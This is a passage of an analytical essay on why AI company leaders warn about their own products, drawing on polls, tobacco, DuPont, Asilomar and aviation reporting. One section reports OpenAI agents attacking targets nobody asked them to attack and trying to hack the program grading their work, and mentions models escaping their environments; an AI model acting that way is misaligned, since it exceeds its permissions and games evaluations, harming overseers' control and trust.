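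Disagreement among experts doesn't always reassure people. In *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999) gave people conflicting estimates of environmental risks and found that they leaned towards the higher one, whoever it came from. Smokers leaned less and were more likely to take a simple average. This fits Slovic's finding that people fear what scientists don't understand. The result may differ from those of the other experiments because these experts disagreed only about the size of a risk, so both estimates implied that there was one. An expert who denies the problem gives people a reason to ignore it. The cigarette companies chose denial, and their customers were less inclined than other people to assume the worst.

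These experiments can't show what decades of advertising did, because they measured opinions within minutes of a single message. The effect might not have lasted a week. Repetition could make it much larger, while hearing from doctors, friends and the companies' opponents could cancel it out. The participants also had no stake comparable to a smoker's addiction. In the climate change experiment, even the participants who saw no petition had already lived through years of real campaigns, so it measured only the effect of one more message. The experiments do show that doubt can work in the way the companies intended, which makes it more plausible that it helped to cause the stall of 1957 to 1963, but they can't show how much of the stall the industry caused.

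### Public opinion on AI in late 2026

Americans are worried about AI, and the most recent polls agree on this despite their different questions:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People were more worried still about humans using AI to harm others.
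- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a September survey. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the split as 64 percent who think it is too fast, 27 percent who think the pace is about right and 8 percent who think it is too slow.
- In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive organisation, but 61 percent of the Republicans it polled also wanted more.
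- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

The 73 percent includes everyone who is concerned about human survival, not only those who expect a catastrophe, and people who agree with a worrying statement in a poll may rarely think about it otherwise. The AP-NORC survey is more informative because respondents rated several goals. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The industry often argues against regulation on the grounds of innovation and competition with China, the two goals the public rated lowest.

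### The 2025 message test

People who are concerned about a risk may not be willing to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would be most likely to get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. The survey, run on 20 and 21 October 2025, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often rate them all highly.

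Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result in calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

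The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that the extinction messages failed to persuade anyone, and nobody counted how many people signed anything. Each theme also had only three messages. One line about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been around zero. Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and want to mobilize the public, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also an argument to make about which message the movement should use. Their result fits what people volunteer in interviews. For example, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

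### Why so many people are worried

The public has become more worried about AI even though AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics. They spent most of that money on electing candidates, so they have hardly tested whether a campaign could reassure people. The AI industry's political networks are also little more than a year old, while the cigarette makers had forty years.

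Visible harm is one likely reason for the worry. Lung cancer took decades to appear, and each smoker could hope to escape it, but people can see a data centre going up near their town and read about a teenager's death. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, and that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. The suicide stories may well be what got people's attention. Visible harm doesn't explain the fear about jobs so well. American unemployment was only about 4 percent when jobs came top of the message test, so much of that fear is about what people expect to happen.

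Distrust probably explains why reassurance achieves so little. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. The group Navigator's respondents most trusted to regulate AI was independent experts outside government and the industry. However, distrust that already existed in 2025 can't by itself explain a rise in 2026.

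Of these reasons, only the companies' own warnings have no parallel in tobacco. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that firms underestimated how much people hate the data centres and AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". The timing gives him some support. AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown in September 2026, and Quinnipiac reported its 73 percent figure by the end of that month. But the heads of AI companies had been warning about extinction since 2023, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 percent in polls up to 2025, so warnings alone had done little to raise it. By the autumn of 2026 people had also heard about models escaping their intended environments, which made the same warnings easier to believe.

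These reasons overlap too much for the existing polls to separate them. A chatbot's part in a suicide is a visible harm, and it also reduces trust in the company. OpenAI's account of its September pause was both a warning and news of something that had gone wrong. Party loyalty matters too, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down and Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to call the risks very serious. A pollster could learn more by randomly assigning people to see a company's warning, a news story about job losses or nothing, then polling them afterwards and again some months later.

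It seems to me that visible harm is the best supported of the three explanations for everyday worries, and that the companies' warnings add mostly to the fear about survival.

Unfamiliarity makes people fear a hazard more, but it explains less of the public's fear of AI than it appears to. If it were the main cause, the heaviest users of AI should want fewer rules, but Navigator found that even they want more regulation.

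## AI companies that warn about their own products

Makers of cigarettes, leaded petrol and asbestos all played down the danger of what they sold. The heads of the leading AI companies have instead told the public for more than three years that their product could wipe out humanity. None of the producers in the older cases gave such warnings, so those cases are little help in explaining why AI companies do.

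### From one sentence to a call to slow down

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on neural networks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement online, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no executives from Meta did. In a preamble, the organizers wrote that they wanted to open up discussion and that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks,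 according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Signing required little of the signatories, because the statement did not commit them to any action.

Amodei has since gone much further. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that AI smarter than humans would do civilization-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and he feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

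Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face incident, which had led OpenAI to pause in August. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

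He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead outlined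 a law that would include mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

### Companies that asked for rules

Companies have often asked governments to regulate them, though they have rarely called their own products deadly. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the best-known explanation. Bruce Yandle, an economist, went to work for a federal council in 1976 hoping to talk regulators out of expensive rules, and was surprised to find that some people in the regulated industries were afraid he would succeed.

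Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, which gives politicians a moral reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they profit when their legal competitors have to close. Yandle traced the pattern back to the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London standard.

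In Yandle's theory, one group, the Baptists, makes the public moral case for a regulation, and another, the bootleggers, profits from it. The head of an AI company plays both roles. But Yandle's theory doesn't require anyone to lie, since the Baptists believe what they say and the bootleggers can stay silent.

Philip Morris is a closer match, because it led the market and publicly supported a law on its own product. In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, in the same law that banned the word "light" on cigarette packs. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, used the company's internal papers to work out what it hoped to gain. Philip Morris had about half of the American market, so it would benefit from any law that kept things as they were. This one exempted products already on sale in February 2007 from the approval required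 for new ones. An internal legal paper from 1998 described an arrangement in which adults accepted the inherent risks of smoking and the government kept them informed. Glantz and his colleagues thought this could also move legal responsibility from the company to the government. They opposed the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case, but the documents support much of their interpretation.

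In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine was addictive, after what *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes as decades of denial. By then nearly all Americans accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, so the company wasn't warning anyone. The AI executives who signed the 2023 statement, however, were warning of a disaster that had not happened and that many experts thought never would.

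DuPont's case is closer still, because it asked for international limits on chemicals whose production it dominated. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of the American capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont responded much as older industries had. It helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

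Customers and regulators turned against CFC spray cans, and American producers lost about a fifth of the world market. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following June, two DuPont scientists calculated that rising CFC production would deplete the ozone layer significantly in almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit.

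*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) shows that DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its mind. Ordinary CFCs had become barely profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors, but no customer would pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of strict American rules. The coalition helped to produce the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries cut production of CFCs.

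Even then DuPont hesitated. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators on 4 March 1988 that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The letter is quoted in *DU PONT*, a Greenpeace paper. Later that month the company announced that it would phase out CFCs, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026).

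AI companies differ from DuPont in two ways. DuPont had a more profitable product to switch to, whereas an AI company that slowed down would be selling the same kind of product later. DuPont also disputed the danger for twelve years, until a discovery by outsiders made its position hard to maintain, while the AI companies' leaders warned about the risks of AI early.

### Four explanations

Critics and defenders of the AI companies have offered four main explanations for the warnings. Each of them leads to different expectations:

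| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| The warnings advertise how powerful the product is | Companies use them on customers and investors, especially when raising money |
| The warnings distract from present harms | People who hear them care less about present harms, and lawmakers neglect those harms |
| The warnings help to win rules that shut out rivals | The companies propose rules that cost their rivals more than themselves |
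| The people giving the warnings believe them | They gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and people with nothing to sell agree |

### Warnings as advertising

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case that the warnings help to sell AI. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, points out that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a technology that doesn't yet have a proven way to earn it back. They need to believe they are buying something extraordinary, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. If AI could do that, he writes, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it.

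Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt that warnings of extinction help sell AI. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurs gaining power. In his examples, AI organizes a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, some company would presumably have used one in a commercial. Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular, and frightening people seems unlikely to change that.

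Investors may react differently from customers. In November 2026, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, according to the Associated Press. The warnings didn't scare buyers away, though Anthropic's fast-growing revenue is enough to explain their interest. A researcher could learn more by giving investors descriptions of a company that differ only in whether they include a warning, and asking what they would pay for its shares.

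Meta's absence from the 2023 statement also counts against this explanation. Meta was raising and spending money on AI too, and would have gained as much as its competitors from seeming to own a dangerously powerful technology.

### Warnings as a distraction

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that AI companies found a new way to do what cigarette makers did. In his account, older industries facing regulation asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives moved the conversation to future harm. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which could cause a catastrophe, always played down that risk.

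Kayser-Bril's main evidence is about lawmakers in the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk covered existing harms such as discrimination, and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months after the speech, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned this in secret.

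The order of events fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since governments had other reasons to soften the law, including worries about falling behind the United States. The final Act still covered AI used in hiring, lending and policing. It also put new duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, including the companies that had warned of extinction. The Commission's original proposal had no such duties.

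Many people share Kayser-Bril's concern. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this concern, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about doomsday and called such stories "fearmongering". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether such talk reduces concern about present harms. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

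The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably change concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read. The second experiment gave some evidence that the extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

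This is good evidence about members of the public who have just read some headlines. But a survey lets people rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. A parliament has limited time and staff, and a newspaper has limited space, so a lawmaker who worries equally about both dangers may still address only one. Hoes and Gilardi did not study lawmakers, so the paper's title goes further than its evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

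Laws such as California's SB 53 could better support Kayser-Bril's argument, since that law's definition of catastrophe leaves out most everyday harms. However, California also passed a law on companion chatbots in the same year.

### Rules that favour the leaders

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's chief AI adviser, made the most prominent version of the accusation about rivals in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". Amodei published a long rebuttal. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owned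 a stake in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025). Both sides had financial interests, including Sacks, since venture capitalists make their money from start-ups.

The argument that AI companies warn about their products to hold back start-ups is weak. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which reserves its strictest rules for the largest developers. A company trying to drive out small rivals would want the strictest rules to apply to those rivals.

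Sacks made a better argument in September 2026, when he answered Amodei's essay. By then he had left his White House post and was chairing the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the two companies were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability.

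Antitrust law gives the companies a reason to want help with a joint slowdown, but each could slow down alone without anyone's permission. In September, outside evaluators were the only one of the three steps that Amodei committed Anthropic to taking by itself. In November, he wrote that Anthropic had also taken first steps towards the wider framework.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, reaches a similar view from a very different political position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that Amodei asks the government to require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Banks have supervisors on the premises because the government puts them there, and Karpf argues that without that backing, evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn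 will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Sacks and Karpf would both rather rely on existing law, Sacks through product liability and Karpf through more aggressive enforcement of Federal Trade Commission rules.

The kind of limit a company asks for also matters. Suppose a leading company's model scores 100 on a capability scale and its rival's scores 90. If both may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay 10 points ahead. If neither may go above 105, the rival can catch up. Amodei, whose company Karpf describes as winning the race, wants limits on speed and wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI has proposed limits on capability. Each company has favoured the type of limit that suits its position. With only two companies this could easily be a coincidence, and there are safety arguments for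 both types, but it is what we would expect if Sacks's explanation is right.

Philip Morris's lawyers hoped that regulation would also protect the company from lawsuits. An approval process that protected AI companies from lawsuits would be very valuable to them, whether or not it improved safety. By contrast, according to Constantin, European rules will treat standalone software as a product from 9 December 2026 and make its maker strictly liable for defects.

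### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers all three of these accusations by arguing that the warnings can't be a corporate invention because they are older than the corporations. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate on AI safety strategy in which Amodei took part. Amodei had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That is close to what he proposed nine years later. Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, some months before he helped to start OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

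These dates are the best evidence in the dispute. They nearly rule out the idea that Amodei made up the danger to sell shares, but they don't show why he repeats the warning now or why he prefers one remedy to another.

Alexander also points to experts outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, more than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander describes these researchers as mostly academics without company affiliations. That may overstate their independence, since Abdalla and Abdalla found that about half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from technology companies. Worried researchers may also be more likely to answer such a survey. Even so, it is hard to treat the fear as a sales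 pitch when most of these people have no AI model to sell.

Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, have devoted themselves to warning about it since 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak out. The third godfather, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A researcher's financial interest in AI therefore doesn't predict which side he will take.

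Some people have risked or given up money because of their views. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, and he was in a position to know what his colleagues thought. But he left because he believed the company was gambling with people's lives, so his case supports the critics' view of Anthropic's conduct as well as Alexander's view of what its staff believe.

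### Conduct that conflicts with the warnings

People might expect executives who think their product could kill everyone to stop making it. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause on more powerful AI systems. Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed acted on it, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen accused the industry of warning about cyberattacks after blocking rules that might have helped. Greg Brockman's $25 million for a group opposed to strict regulation also seems at odds with the industry's warnings. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

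Amodei answers that others would build the technology anyway. He argues that if a careful company leads, it can show rivals that safe practices make business sense and can stop authoritarian governments from getting there first. Plenty of sincere people accept this argument, but a company could use it to justify almost any conduct, including going faster as easily as going slower. Anthropic's continued work on AI is therefore weak evidence of whether its warnings are sincere.

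In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. DuPont made much the same promise in 1975. Both companies reserved the right to decide when the evidence was strong enough, and in March 1988 DuPont was still telling senators that it wasn't. DuPont eventually kept its promise, after the ozone hole had made the danger plain and the company expected to profit from the substitutes.

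### How belief and profit go together

Serazio and Alexander disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, because an honest warning can still impress an investor. Alexander's evidence is mostly about where the belief that AI is dangerous came from, while Serazio is concerned with what that belief does for AI companies once people hear it.

Funding can have an effect without changing anyone's mind. In Holman and Bruner's model of industry funding, a company gets the results it wants by supporting scientists whose methods already tend to produce them. Something similar could happen with founders. Among the people who sincerely worried about AI in 2013, some thought nobody should build it and others thought careful people should build it first. Investors had a reason to fund only the second group, so the worried people who now run large AI companies are those whose worries allow them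 to run one. Their sincere concern also helps the business. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why.

Self-interest can also influence which solution a person favors more than how much he fears the danger. He may be right about the danger and still find it easier to believe in a solution that keeps his own company ahead. This explanation fits Amodei's record better than either a cynical plot or pure principle. He had these fears before his company existed, but most of his proposals would burden it less than its competitors.

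One executive's sincerity also has limited value to the public, because it doesn't bind his company. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, while Amodei was in charge. The company now has public shareholders, who may want faster growth than he does, and a successor might not share his fears.

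## Telling a warning sign from ordinary business conduct

Outsiders can't see whether an executive is sincere, so many critics judge AI companies by comparing their conduct with that of tobacco and asbestos makers. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) makes this comparison explicitly in *We've been here before!*, writing that companies have often lied to sell products and that the technology industry is "no different. Why should they be?" Her main evidence is that AI companies fund researchers and institutes, often with little acknowledgement.

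### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Past companies that hid the harm their products did also funded scientists, made public pledges and lobbied against rules.
2. AI companies fund scientists, make public pledges and lobby against rules.
3. Therefore AI companies are probably hiding harm.

Companies that misled the public have funded scientists, but a company that funds scientists isn't necessarily misleading the public. Funding scientists is a warning sign only if companies that mislead the public do it clearly more often than companies that don't. Nearly all burglars own gloves, for example, but so does nearly everyone else, so owning gloves is no reason to suspect someone of burglary. Carmakers helped pay for a soot study whose findings went against them, so companies do sometimes fund research honestly.

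After listing the car, tobacco, asbestos, oil and soft drink industries, Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that people should expect much the same conduct from social media, search engines and AI, because evidence of harm can lead to rules that cut profits. This argument is better than pointing to a resemblance because it explains why a company would deceive anyone. But every company with a possibly harmful product has that motive, including the ones that behave well. The motive is a reason to watch the whole industry, but it doesn't show which companies are lying.

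Predictions drawn from the older cases can also fail. Some scholars expect AI companies to gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators in this way, though companies have other routes to officials, and citation counts can't show which comments officials relied on.

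### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 companies sell products that might be dangerous, and 200 of them (20 percent) are misleading the public.

| Sign | Misleading companies that show it | Honest companies that show it | Chance that a company with the sign is misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It funds outside research | 176 of 200 (88%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 176 of 816, or 22% |
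| It can block publication of research it funds | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 100 of 180, or 56% |

Misleading companies are 1.1 times as likely as others to fund research, so learning that a company does so raises the chance that it is misleading only from 20 to 22 percent. They are five times as likely to have the power to block publication, so learning that a company has this power raises the chance from 20 to 56 percent. Using odds is a quicker way to get the same answers. A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying the first number by 1.1 or 5 gives odds of 1.1 to 4 (22 percent) or 5 to 4 (56 percent).

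Weak signs can add up if they are independent of one another, but they rarely are. Ten independent signs, each 1.1 times as common among misleading companies, would raise the chance to 39 percent. But a large company with a policy department will fund academics, hire former officials and join trade bodies mostly because it is large, so someone who notices all three has learned little more than someone who notices one. A long list of tactics, such as the 64 that Legg and colleagues collected, can therefore look more damning than it is.

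The starting estimate also matters, because two people who agree on the strength of a warning sign can still disagree about the company. A person who began at 5 percent should move to 21 percent after learning that a company can block publication, while a person who began at 50 percent should move to 83 percent.

How sure someone needs to be depends on what they propose to do. A court should be much more than 56 percent sure before it fines a company for fraud. But a 20 percent chance that a company is misleading people about a serious danger would be ample reason for an independent audit. Critics who want audits therefore don't have to prove that AI companies are like tobacco companies.

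### The cases that reached court

Nobody can replace the invented figures with real ones, mainly because historians got their evidence from lawsuits. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), which describes an AI tool for searching company archives, reports that five decades of American lawsuits have brought out hundreds of millions of pages from the makers of tobacco, drugs, chemicals, food, firearms and fossil fuels. The collection in San Francisco alone has about 150 million.

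A lawsuit of this kind needs injured people, lawyers who expect to win and a company with money. Companies that looked for harm and found none, or found it and warned people, seldom end up in such archives. Historians can therefore estimate how many companies proven to be deceptive funded scientists, which would fill in one column of the table above, but they have almost no data for the column on honest companies.

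The known cases also leave out companies whose deception was never discovered. They involve companies that wrote things down, kept the papers and got sued, and a more careful company might have shown different signs. Akselrad and Proctor add that employees wrote some of the surviving memos with a future lawsuit in mind, a habit they call "eavescasting". Internal documents that look innocent are therefore weaker evidence of innocence than they seem.

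Insisting on court papers as proof could mean acting too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about tobacco, whose makers shared their evidence only under legal pressure, after a public health crisis that had lasted decades. That risk is a good reason to require disclosure now, but it doesn't make a weak warning sign any stronger. Evidence about honest conduct has to come from outside the courts, and fields that reported their own hazards are a place to start.

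### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He put off his experiments because other scientists feared that bacteria carrying the virus's DNA might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain kinds of gene splicing until they understood the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and every laboratory observed it.

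The following February, 155 people, 21 of them from the news media, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Public agencies paid for the meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. Nearly all agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers contained it with physical barriers and weakened organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976.

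The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be largely unfounded. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that scientists had by then done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Officials had relaxed the guidelines as knowledge grew, until most of the experiments were unregulated.

The organizers of the Asilomar meeting did several things that would look suspicious if a chemical company had done them. They limited who could attend. They asked that nobody copy the tapes of the discussion, because they had promised participants that the recordings were only for the archive. They also deliberately left out the ethics of genetically engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organize the meeting and so are not neutral, put this down to lack of time and the remoteness of the applications. They count it as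 a success that the scientists avoided restrictive national legislation, which is what critics accuse companies of trying to do with voluntary pledges. But nobody has shown that the scientists hid a danger, so a narrow agenda and a wish to head off a law are evidently common among honest people too.

The scientists also did things that are much harder to imagine a deceiver doing. They pointed out the hazard before any outsider did, stopped their own work, and let journalists watch them argue about it.

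*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers Asilomar as a model for AI, but the researchers who paused their gene-splicing work gave up much less than an AI company would. Gene splicing had no practical application yet, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes tension even then between safety concerns and commercial hopes. The pause also lasted only months, and no rival laboratory ignored it.

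### Aviation's confidential reports

Airlines have always had a lot of money at stake while reporting their mistakes. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a controller and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021).

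The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the scheme received no reports in six months. The pilots' union wanted someone other than the regulator to receive the reports, and NASA took over the job in April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that a pilot or controller who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, unless the case involved a crime or an accident or the person has broken the rules in the past five years. NASA removes the names and destroys the original report. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts.

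Flying is safe even though the aviation industry reports many faults, so the number of faults an industry admits is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Likewise, an AI company whose system card lists many faults may have looked harder for them than its rivals did, and critics who punish it for the list give the others a reason to publish less.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reports that investigators found 15,214 cases of helicopters and commercial aircraft coming close to each other there in just over three years. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*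 (2026), criticizes the FAA for failing to analyse such data properly or act in time. According to the Washington Examiner, an investigator told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed the events one by one to see who had broken a rule. Managers had also often discouraged reports because the reports made a facility look bad. California's new collection of AI incident reports could fail in the same way if officials file each report without looking for a pattern.

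### How often alarms turn out to be false

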